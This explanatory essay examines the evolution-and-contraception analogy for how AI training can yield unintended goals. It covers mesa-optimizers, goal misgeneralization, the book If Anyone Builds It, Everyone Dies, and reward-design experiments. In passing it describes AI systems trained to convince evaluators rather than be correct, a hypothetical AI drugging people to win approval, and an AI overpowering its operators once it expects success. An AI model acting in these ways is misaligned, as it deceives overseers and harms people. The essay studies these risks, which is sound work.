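# Evolution and human contraception as an analogy for AI training that produces unintended goals

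## The analogy and the terms needed to follow it

Writers on AI risk use the evolution analogy to explain how a trained AI system could end up with goals its makers did not intend. Over many generations, natural selection favoured traits that led people to leave descendants. Those traits included desires for things such as sex and sweet food, and in the conditions of the time, people who acted on these desires tended to have more surviving children. People today still have the same desires, but contraception allows a couple to satisfy the desire for sex for decades and have two children, or none.

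Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well on some measure. If selection for descendants produced creatures that care more about sex than about descendants, then training for a high score might produce a system that pursues something that merely accompanied a high score during training. When people use the system in new conditions, pursuing that thing could stop producing a high score.

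Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, why evolution would produce brains that invent condoms. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is more technical and gives the decision not to have children as a possible example of humans doing badly by evolution's measure. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison evocative and "to some extent, an existence proof", meaning one real case that shows something can happen, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

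### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Suppose some people have a stronger taste for ripe fruit, eat a little better because of it in years when food is scarce, and raise slightly more children. If their children tend to inherit the taste, it will become more common over the following generations. This can happen even if nobody wants descendants or knows that tastes are heritable.

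An organism's fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave. An organism can also spread its gene variants by helping its relatives reproduce, because they carry many of the same variants. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through both its own offspring and its relatives. People writing about AI often call it inclusive genetic fitness.

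If a woman who could raise four children spends some of her time helping her younger sister, she might raise only three, while her sister raises three more than she could have alone. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, which means that if the elder sister inherited a rare gene variant from one parent, there is a one-in-two chance that the younger inherited it too. Biologists therefore give each additional niece or nephew half the weight of a child of her own. The elder sister's total is 4 if she doesn't help and 3 + (½ × 3) = 4.5 if she does, so a gene variant that inclines people to help in such circumstances will tend to spread, even though the helpers have fewer children. If her help had led to only one extra child, her total would have been 3.5 and the variant would have tended to die out.

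The general condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. For the sisters, *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the *c* of 1. Only children the younger sister would not have raised without the elder's help count toward *b*.

A person without children does not necessarily have an inclusive fitness of zero, so someone who cites a childless aunt as a failure by evolution's standard may be mistaken. For most purposes in AI writing, "leaving descendants" is close enough and easier to follow.

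### How developers train a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the weights as the strengths of connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a network that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network takes in a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels as 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and outputs a single number, which should be 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat.

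The network's parameters start out random, and its output is useless. Training then adjusts them by repeating a procedure called gradient descent. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss function compares that output with the right answer. The result is a number, the loss, which is larger the worse the output was. For every parameter, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next example.

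A network with one parameter shows the calculation. Let the output be *w* times the input, and let the training example have an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. Taking the square of the error as the loss gives 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that the loss falls as *w* rises. The program moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of its size:

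new *w* = old *w* − (learning rate × slope)

With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After enough steps, *w* settles near 3, where the output is right. In a large model, the same thing happens to billions of parameters at once. The cycle repeats billions of times, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), which covers the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares.

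Developers keep some examples out of training and use them as a test because, as Hanada explains, a network could memorise the answers to everything it trained on and still fail on new data. But the test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a good test score is weak evidence about how the network will behave in very different situations, and much of the worry behind the analogy is about those situations.

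Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, predicting each next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The loss is high when the network gave the actual next word a low probability. Pretraining takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant.

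Reinforcement learning usually follows training on next-word prediction. The model produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more probable. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Reproductive success looks more like a reward than like a next-word loss, because no ancestor had a right answer to copy.

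"Training criterion" here means whatever a process scores and favours, which is reproductive success in evolution and loss or reward in AI training. The calculation above uses only the network's outputs and their scores, not any goal inside the network, so any internal arrangement that yields the same outputs on the training examples earns the same loss. MIRI's *The Problem* concludes from this that developers have no method for getting a particular inner property into a system or for verifying that it is there. The mechanics alone support the weaker claim that a good score does not by itself determine what a system is pursuing, which is all the analogy needs as a starting point.

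### Proxies, distribution shift and two kinds of misalignment

A proxy is something that correlated with success on the training criterion while training or evolution shaped the system. The standard human example is sweetness, which correlated with calories. According to AI Frontiers, people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but the trait that spread was enjoying the taste of sugar. People have since invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

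Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI agent learning to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The designers give it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in all of those mazes. Redness is a proxy for doors, and an agent that seeks red things will do as well in training as one that seeks doors.

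The difference shows up only under distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped a system and those it later encounters. For human appetites, the shift is from a world where sweet things were mostly fruit and honey to one with supermarkets. For the agent in the maze, it could be new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The agent might walk to the blue doors, or it might use the navigation skills it learned in training to reach the red objects instead. The training rewards alone do not determine which it will do.

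That remaining skill matters because an agent that bumped into walls in the new mazes would also have failed under distribution shift, but in a less interesting and usually safer way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term in its title for cases where a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. Similarly, people who use contraception plan careers, households and holidays very capably, but they don't aim to have as many descendants as possible.

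Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system pursues a goal that differs from the criterion it was trained on. Contraception is the human example. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had been rewarded for collecting the coin, so the problem was the goal it learned rather than the training criterion.

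Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the terms inner and outer alignment, meant something narrower. They were concerned with networks that search among possible plans for those that do well by some internal objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They contrast it with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so. On this account, most organisms, such as plants, are closer to the bottle cap because they follow rules of thumb that selection has filtered. Human brains do search and plan, which is why the analogy is about people rather than plants. More recent work tends to drop the requirement that the network searches. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes the inner alignment problem as ensuring, even with a perfect reward, that a model pursues the intended objective and not a correlated proxy. This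 broader usage is easier to apply because an evaluator can observe an agent pursuing the wrong objective without first establishing whether it contains a search process.

Outer misalignment occurs when the training criterion fails to capture what the designers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The designers wanted correct answers but trained for the evaluators' approval. A human example has to come from outside evolution. For instance, a school that wants educated pupils might pay its teachers by exam marks, and the teachers might then spend the year drilling pupils on past papers.

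The analogy is about what can go wrong when an AI's training criterion is exactly what its designers intended. Evolution can't provide an example of a criterion that falls short of its designer's intention, because natural selection has no designer. Contraception is therefore the wrong example for showing the danger of giving an AI badly worded instructions.

### The correspondence, row by row

Laid out in full, the analogy pairs the parts of human evolution with the parts of AI development like this:

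| Human evolution | AI development |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training |
| Genome | Parameters |
| Reproductive success | Reward |
| Ancestral environment | Training data |
| Modern life | Deployment (people using the finished system) |

Critics dispute several of these rows, and some people who rely on the analogy partly agree with them. MIRI grants that deep learning finds improvements much less randomly than natural selection does, but holds that the important similarity is that both settle early on simple, workable solutions and build on them.

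A more basic objection concerns the pairing of reproductive success with reward. According to the essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the claim that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness is verbal shorthand and technically incorrect. An AI developer chooses a reward, and a computer calculates it for each output. No one calculates a person's fitness and adjusts the person accordingly; biologists work out fitness afterwards from who left descendants.

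Modern life differs from deployment in that selection still acts on people who use contraception, whereas a deployed model's parameters typically stay fixed until its developers train it again.

The genome row is the most problematic, because a network's parameters produce its behaviour directly, while a genome builds a brain, which then learns for decades. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), remarks that the comparison would be closer if evolution had selected over entire brains. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers a different table in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He matches evolution to the engineers, the genome to the program code they write, a person's learning over a lifetime to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained model.

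## Choosing a version: sex, sugar and ice cream in books and talks

The examples usually used to explain the analogy (contraception, artificial sweeteners, ice cream and the peacock's tail) illustrate different points. Several predate their use in AI and come from arguments among biologists, anthropologists and psychologists about whether people behave as though they were trying to spread their genes.

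### Before AI

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described bodies as machines that carry genes and help them spread. The first edition ends by claiming that humans alone can rebel against "the tyranny of the selfish replicators", and a note in the 1989 edition adds that people do so in a small way whenever they use contraception. Dawkins was answering critics who had read the book as saying that genes dictate what people do, and he presented contraception as welcome evidence of human freedom.

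The anthropologist Donald Symons argued that selection had left people with many specific desires but no general desire for fitness. He was objecting to some researchers in the 1980s who tested Darwinian ideas about human customs by counting children, on the assumption that people generally act in ways that maximise their fitness. If people did want to maximise their fitness, Symons wrote in a 1992 chapter, men would compete intensely to donate to sperm banks. Few men show any interest, although a donor can have many children without raising any of them.

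In the same volume, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote the sentence that AI writers still repeat: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation when it behaves as the trait inclines it to, whether or not that still helps it reproduce. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example that cheeseburgers still taste good to people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients. If taste buds tracked fitness, these people might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

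The two descriptions are hard to tell apart in the conditions that shaped an animal, because the animal leaves offspring by executing its adaptations. Their predictions differ once conditions change, which is why most popular examples involve modern technology.

Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) brought these ideas to a large audience. Pinker explains that people seek sex for its pleasures, not to propagate their genes, even though the pleasures exist because they led to propagation. Pinker, who was childless by choice, added that if his genes didn't like it, "they can go jump in the lake". The book also contains an earlier version of the ice cream example. Pinker observes that people evolved a liking for the sweetness of ripe fruit and the creaminess of fats, not for strawberry cheesecake, which supplies both in huge doses.

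### How the idea entered AI writing

Yudkowsky wrote about this theme in two blog posts published two days apart in November 2007. The first, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, borrows its title from Tooby and Cosmides and is mostly about distinguishing a thing's origin from its contents. A screwdriver exists because a designer imagined turning screws, but nothing in the metal records that purpose, and the screwdriver won't change shape to fit a different screw. Similarly, a taste for sugar exists because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children, but the taste contains nothing about children. Someone with the same taste today may eat more chocolate, put on weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, the reverse of the pattern that produced the taste.

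The second post, *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why people don't care about inclusive fitness directly. Yudkowsky thinks a creature that did could exist in principle. It would eat because it had worked out that food leads to offspring. It would have no interest in sex with birth control and would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful.

Yudkowsky gives a historical explanation for why humans are different. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards that had to be closely tied to behaviour. An apple tastes good at once, but it contributes to offspring by adding fat that helps an animal survive the winter and mate in spring, and no early brain could follow that chain. When hominids became able to plan, they planned how to get what their brains already found rewarding, because adding planning to the old system was a far smaller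 change than rebuilding the system around fitness. They also had no concept of inclusive fitness to use in their plans.

Neither post discusses AI training. *Godshatter* even contrasts evolution with a human engineer, who would have written the goal directly into a brain that could plan and so avoided the invention of condoms. The later argument about AI relies instead on a similarity between developers and natural selection.

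In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave a technical version of that comparison as part of a general claim about mesa-optimizers. Their reason for expecting proxies doesn't depend on the order in which animals evolved. Working out how every action affects a remote criterion takes a lot of computation, so a training process that favours simple, fast solutions will tend to favour objectives that are easier to evaluate.

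Scott Alexander's blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives general readers a version of the story in which nothing goes wrong. For a long time, selection produced only fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later, more complicated animals had drives such as hunger and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. Alexander's own hunger leads him to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, a behaviour evolution could not have installed. This version is a useful first step for listeners who doubt that a training process can produce anything with goals.

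*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue about AI between a fictional optimist and a fictional pessimist. The pessimist gives the usual reason for returning to evolution, which is that it is the only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. If so, an explainer who wants that kind of precedent has to use evolution and can choose only which human behaviour to describe.

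### Tegmark and Christian

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) keeps Dawkins's language of rebellion. Tegmark writes that people are loyal to their feelings, not their genes, and cites birth control and zero-calorie sweeteners as ways to get the feelings without the consequences. He then considers an AI that starts out with the goals its makers gave it. In his example, if ants had built you to help with their anthills and you later reached your present level of understanding, you would probably not spend the rest of your life on anthills.

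Tegmark worries that a system could outgrow a goal as it learns more about the world. In the version from Hubinger and colleagues, the system may never have had the intended goal, and new situations only reveal this. The two problems call for different precautions, because a thorough early check of an AI's goals could catch one that was wrong from the start but might not show that the AI would later abandon the intended one.

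Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) discusses evolution in the context of reinforcement learning. Reproduction happens too rarely and too late for an animal to learn much from it, so animals need more frequent rewards, such as the pleasure of eating. Developers face a similar problem when they choose rewards for a machine that has to learn a long task. This version of the story is largely about the difficulty of choosing good rewards, so it is closer to outer misalignment.

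### Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story at greater length, and mainly through food, in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book. Lawfare describes their analogy in terms of ice cream, Doritos and other unhealthy products in modern supermarkets. The AI Frontiers summary of the book uses sucralose and the peacock's tail and doesn't mention contraception.

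In one passage of the chapter, aliens study human evolution and try to guess what people will like to eat. A blog post about the passage, *And it was surprisingly good*, explains the reasoning. The aliens could know that human taste buds respond to fat and sugar, because these provide energy that human bodies can use. If they had studied evolution very closely, they might also expect a craving for salt. They would then predict that people would enjoy raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. They would not predict ice cream, which people mass-produce and sell in shops.

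In *Adaptation-Executers* (2007), Yudkowsky called ice cream a superstimulus, an exaggerated version of something that an animal evolved to respond to, and wrote that a scoop contained more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. That claim is wrong as stated, and a speaker who repeats it can easily be corrected. Ice cream is typically about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is about 82% sugar, so equal weights of honey and pure animal fat make a mixture that is about 41% sugar and 50% fat, and hunter-gatherers could get both ingredients. The book's bear fat example uses this fact to show that people had a richer food within reach and came to prefer something else.

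Sucralose takes the argument a step further than ice cream because it supplies none of the calories that made a sweet tooth useful. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commercial study guide, puts it directly after the ice cream example. AI Frontiers draws the parallel with an AI trained to win expressions of approval. With more power over its surroundings, the AI might drug people to make them express happiness. Or it might have some stranger preference, whose satisfaction would resemble human flourishing as little as sucralose resembles sugar.

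On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* adds the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to do so. A squirrel that hoarded as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would need concepts of winter, food and mating, and the ancestors of squirrels had to get through many winters without them. The urge was much easier for selection to produce, and it was good enough, even though some studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced.

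Squirrels and beavers show that an animal can have a useful drive without understanding its use. They are much weaker examples of why anyone should fear the result, because a beaver that ignores a silent leak is just failing, like a maze agent that bumps into walls. An explainer needs human examples to show competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares state the comparison that the 2007 posts lacked. They write that the developers of modern AI play the role of natural selection, not that of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. The rest of the chapter depends on this claim, and they know readers will question it. *Resources for Chapter 4*, also on the book's website, lists how gradient descent differs from natural selection among the questions the chapter covers.

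### Soares's spoken version

Soares begins the story with food in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. In the ancestral environment, people's enjoyment of sweet and fatty things led them to eat healthily, and an observer would have seen little wrong, except perhaps how eagerly they ate honeycomb. Then people invented fast food, Oreos and Doritos. Soares concludes that a slight difference between what a creature pursues and what its training favoured can grow large when the creature gets better technology.

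Greenberg then asks why people shouldn't take hope from the improvement in chatbots' behaviour from one generation to the next. Soares responds by switching from food to birth control and comparing two theories about early humans. In one, they care about reproduction itself and will compete for places at sperm banks and egg banks once they have the technology. In the other, they care about different things and will invent birth control. Under both theories, early humans will have more children as they get smarter, so seeing this happen doesn't help show which theory is right.

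Soares uses the sperm bank as Symons did, to show listeners how people would behave if they cared about the criterion, which the story about Doritos does not show. Anyone adapting the talk should keep the sperm bank, because without it listeners would hear only a complaint about junk food.

### What each example shows and what it wrongly suggests

| Example | What happens | What it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
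| Contraception | People have sex and prevent pregnancy | An agent can satisfy a desire while blocking the outcome that once made the desire useful |
| Sucralose | People sweeten food with something that has no calories | An agent can make a substitute that has the proxy without the thing it used to indicate |
| Ice cream | People make and eat a rich food that their ancestors never met | A taste that was useful among the old options can favour something quite different among new ones |
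| Peacock's tail | Males grow long, costly tails that peahens prefer | Selection can lead to results that are hard to predict |

Contraception is the best example of a capable agent knowingly pursuing something other than what it was selected for. Many people who use it know why sexual desire evolved but don't want more children as a result. This makes it a good reply to someone who assumes that an intelligent enough AI would work out what its makers intended and adopt that as its goal.

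The contraception example, especially as Dawkins and Tegmark word it, can also mislead listeners into picturing an AI that has the right goal but resents and rejects it. Couples who use contraception aren't rejecting a goal of maximising their descendants, because they never had one. They also prevent pregnancy on purpose, whereas an AI might damage what its makers care about as a side effect of pursuing something else. And contraception doesn't always lower fitness, since parents who space their births may raise more of their children successfully.

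Listeners are also likely to side with the people in the story. Pinker was cheerful about not passing on his genes, and Yudkowsky ended *Godshatter* glad that humans are not fitness maximisers. An audience could reasonably conclude that misalignment turned out well and might do so again. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution's failure to produce pure fitness maximisers had results worth celebrating, including love, friendship and beauty. But they argue that humans are now in evolution's position, and that these are among the things they could lose. Anyone who uses contraception as an example should make this reversal explicit.

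Sucralose is the clearest illustration of a proxy, because chemists have separated the sweetness from the calories, but it is a weak illustration of harm. Where food is plentiful, someone who replaces sugar with sucralose may end up healthier, and perhaps no less likely to pass on their genes. Tegmark's sweetener drinkers choose it because they don't want to gain weight. A listener could conclude that clever agents find harmless ways to satisfy their odd preferences, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares want to convey.

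Ice cream and fast food are familiar examples that don't require anyone to talk about sex, which helps in a classroom or on the radio. But people often regret overeating, so the example sounds like a story about weak willpower and suggests that a misaligned AI would also regret its behaviour and welcome correction. Speakers who use food examples may also replace reproduction with health, as Soares and Greenberg both do when they talk about eating well and staying alive. Natural selection favours health only so far as it helps people leave descendants, and someone with a poor diet can still have several children.

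The version with aliens can suggest that nobody could have predicted anything. Josie drew roughly that lesson in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Chapters 3 and 4*, a post for a university course, writing that the link between how humans were trained and what they prefer "could have never been predicted". A bear fat experiment supports a weaker conclusion. *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving rendered bear fat, bought from a company in Vermont, with honey and salt flakes at a gathering of bloggers and asking them to rate it against ice cream. Among the six people who answered, both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one rated them equal.

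The tasters had volunteered to try bear fat and compared it with ice cream from memory, so the result is weak evidence about the general public, but it does show that the aliens' guess was not absurd. One commenter on the post argued that the aliens could have done better with a little more thought, since cows are far easier to farm than bears, and cream is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat. Another replied that such explanations are easy to find after the fact. On this evidence, the aliens could have predicted the general kind of food but would have struggled to name the product. An explainer can safely claim that much, but not that training reveals nothing about what a system will want.

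Unlike the other examples, the peacock's tail does not illustrate inner misalignment or distribution shift, because a peacock with a showy tail does well by natural selection's measure in the environment that shaped it. AI Frontiers presents the tail as a trait that seems to run counter to survival, since it makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch, but the measure is reproductive success. On the standard account, peahens prefer males with showy tails, so those males father more chicks. Sons tend to inherit the tail and daughters the preference, and each can reinforce the other over many generations. The tail does support the claim that the results of an optimisation process can be hard to foresee, but a speaker who offers it as a case of evolution failing to get what it selected for is making a mistake that any biologist in the audience will notice.

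## Deciding what the analogy is meant to prove

People use the story of contraception to support three conclusions of very different strength:

- Developers can train a system for one thing and get a system that wants something else, which becomes visible once conditions change.
- It is hard to predict what the system will want.
- A system that behaves well now will stop behaving well as its abilities grow.

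The human story nearly establishes the first conclusion by itself. The other two need premises about AI that we can't get from facts about humans, and an explainer who goes straight from the first conclusion to the last leaves those premises out.

### A goal that selection cannot tell from the right one

An invented example shows how selection can produce the wrong goal. Three foods are available to an animal, with these made-up scores:

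| Food | Sweetness | Fitness value |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | 8 | 4 |
| Unripe fruit | 3 | 1 |
| Leaves | 1 | 0 |

One kind of animal, the sweetness-seeker, eats whatever is sweetest. Another, the fitness-seeker, works out which food will give it the most descendants and eats that. Both choose ripe fruit and score 4. If there is no ripe fruit, both choose unripe fruit. They rank the three foods in the same order, so they behave identically whichever of these foods are available, and selection cannot favor either one.

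Now suppose working out the fitness value of a meal takes time and energy worth 0.5. The sweetness-seeker still scores 4, but the fitness-seeker scores 3.5. Selection therefore favours the sweetness-seeker, and after enough generations there may be no fitness-seekers left.

Then somebody invents a diet drink with a sweetness of 10 and a fitness value of 0. The sweetness-seeker chooses the drink and its fitness score falls to 0, while a fitness-seeker would keep eating fruit and scoring 3.5. The sweetness-seeker has the same goal as before and pursues it just as well; only the available options have changed.

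The drink could still have caused trouble if it had been around from the start. If it is on offer at a fraction *p* of meals, and ripe fruit at all of them, the sweetness-seeker averages 4 × (1 − *p*), which beats the fitness-seeker's 3.5 as long as *p* is below one in eight. Even if the drink is common, fitness-seekers may not win, because an animal that loves sweetness but hates the drink's aftertaste scores 4 at every meal without calculating anything. That animal will be fooled by the next sweet, worthless food that tastes slightly different.

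### When the best built-in reward differs from fitness

The example depends on the assumption that pursuing fitness directly has a drawback. Hubinger and colleagues expected one because of the computation required, and other researchers have studied the question with simulations and mathematics.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward selection should build into an animal that learns during its lifetime. They defined the optimal reward *r\** for a given learning agent as

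*r\** = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of an agent's life when it learns from reward *r* in a randomly chosen environment, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many such lives. To find *r\**, one tries each candidate reward on learning agents and keeps the one whose agents are fittest on average. Fitness itself is one of the candidates, so *r\** can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly, and the experiments tested whether it could do better.

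In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many did better than any reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was, which made thirst unpleasant in its own right. Every reward that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst in this way. If the penalty was too large, agents found relief from thirst so rewarding that they did not eat often enough.

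Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes a foraging experiment in which the gap was far larger. A simulated bird searched three corridors for worms that it could not see until it was on the same square. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms, birds that moved at random caught 60.5, and birds with the best reward caught 408.7. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on doing something the bird had not done recently as on eating. Birds rewarded only for eating tended to get stuck because they had learned a faulty picture of their world, in which food stayed where they had last found it, and the reward for novelty made up for this fault.

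The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) reached a similar result about human desires in *Information, evolution and utility*, which asks why people value anything other than descendants. In their model, an animal decides whether to eat. Let δ be its estimate of how much eating will change its chance of reproducing, and let *y* be the pleasure of eating, measured on the same scale. The animal eats if *y* + δ is more than 0. If it processes information flawlessly, the best value of *y* is 0, because it will then eat exactly when eating improves its chance of reproducing.

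But suppose that after years of plenty it underestimates the risk of famine and puts δ at −0.01 when the true figure is +0.02. Any *y* above 0.01 now leads it to the right choice. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that caring only about the final outcome is optimal for an agent that processes information perfectly and, apart from special cases, for no other agent. They also explain why selection adjusted desires instead of supplying better information. Mutations can easily strengthen or weaken a sexual urge, but it is vastly harder for them to produce an animal that knows a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth.

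The benefit of a different reward depends on how far ahead the agent can plan, which matters for AI. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many moves ahead a foraging agent could plan, this time with the worm in view. An agent that could not plan moved randomly whatever its reward. An agent that could plan eight moves ahead could reach the worm from anywhere, and no reward worked better than a plain reward for eating. Between these extremes, a different reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra moves of planning.

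The case for expecting proxies is strongest when a system is limited at the time its goals form. A system that becomes more capable later might still keep its proxies, as people have done since they learned about inclusive fitness. The experiments also searched through rewards for very simple learners, so they show which rewards score best but not which goals gradient descent will produce in a large network.

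Even so, the first conclusion is well supported. A real case and a plausible mechanism together refute the idea that training for something always produces a system that wants it. But few informed listeners hold that idea. In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist calls it "a really dumb idea" and says that whether training for X yields X depends on what X is and how one trains for it. Someone who already thinks this will need more argument than the contraception example provides.

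### Predicting what the system will want

A system can have a goal its developers didn't intend and still be easy to predict. Anyone who knows that the invented animal seeks sweetness can predict that it will choose the diet drink. The second conclusion also requires that many goals fit the training record and that observers not know which of them training tends to produce.

Observers must also be unable to find out by testing. Giving the sweetness-seeker a diet drink would reveal its goal, but some tests of an AI are harder to arrange. In point 14, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of a list of difficulties that Yudkowsky posted in 2022, describes an AI that first seriously considers overpowering its operators when it expects to succeed, by which time the test is no longer safe to run. Yudkowsky grants that developers can imitate the situation earlier, but he expects any training against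 bad behaviour there to produce fixes that later fail.

In *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist and a pessimist debate how predictable humans were. The optimist thinks that aliens who watched early humans could have guessed that humans with advanced technology would care about "sex and sugar and fun" and not about gene frequencies. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could have guessed this, but adds that the same aliens would also foresee today's chatbots developing concerns for which humans have no words. On this view, someone who understands the training process well enough can predict the resulting goals, but human developers do not understand it that well.

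How much this matters depends on how exact the prediction has to be. A forecast of an AI's goals as rough as the aliens' guess of bear fat and honey might be good enough if a wide range of goals would turn out tolerably for people. The pessimist assumes that the range is tiny, and supposes that a future people can survive requires specifying 100 bits of information about the AI's goals, which amounts to picking one possibility out of about 10³⁰. The optimist suspects that the range is wider and that approximately right goals could preserve much of what people value. The contraception example can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show how much harm an AI would do if its goals were only approximately right.

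### How much of the 2025 book rests on evolution

Critics often treat the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an argument from evolution to catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill summarised it that way in a review and replied with a list of advantages that AI developers have over natural selection. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, objected that the summary left out most of the argument. In Gillen's reconstruction, the chapter adds premises in stages:

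| Premise | What follows once it is added |
|---|---|
| The link between training and preferences is complicated, and people don't understand it well | Alignment is not trivial, and fools should not attempt it |
| Some of the complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to patch | Alignment is harder still, to a degree that depends on the most troublesome complications |
| Some complications appear only after an AI has deliberated and learned a lot, has reflected on and corrected itself, or has built new AIs | Removing them all is unrealistically difficult with anything like current understanding |

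Evolution supports only the first row, which is also supported by the book's examples of odd behaviour in real AI systems. Gillen also reads that row narrowly, as a claim about a single training run in which nobody stops to inspect the result and make changes. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, their message would be that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

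The reconstruction changes what counts as a good objection. Most of MacAskill's list concerns developers' ability to notice and correct problems, so it applies to the second row, not the first. Gillen thinks the book's examples of strange chatbot behaviour show that current methods of doing this are not working well. But Gillen observes that the chapter gives only brief support for the claim that complications are hard to spot, and none for the claim that they are hard to patch. A critic could therefore accept everything the chapter infers from evolution and still find the argument incomplete.

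One person replied that very few readers would confidently take the argument as narrowly as Gillen did. The book doesn't clearly separate a single training run from the whole development process, in which people examine intermediate results and adjust. If the argument was only about single runs, they said, Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain how it extends to the way developers actually work. Gillen didn't remember them doing so either, but thought that general readers who accepted the premises about spotting and patching could work out the rest. Another person added that the book offers rough arguments, not proofs, so a critic who finds the supporting points weak may fairly say the case rests mostly on the analogy.

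The reply is probably right about how people read the book. The student Josie, for instance, drew a much stronger lesson from the chapter than the one in Gillen's first row. But Gillen's version is the better plan for someone writing a new explanation, because each premise is explicit and a listener can ask for evidence for it.

### Abilities that outrun alignment

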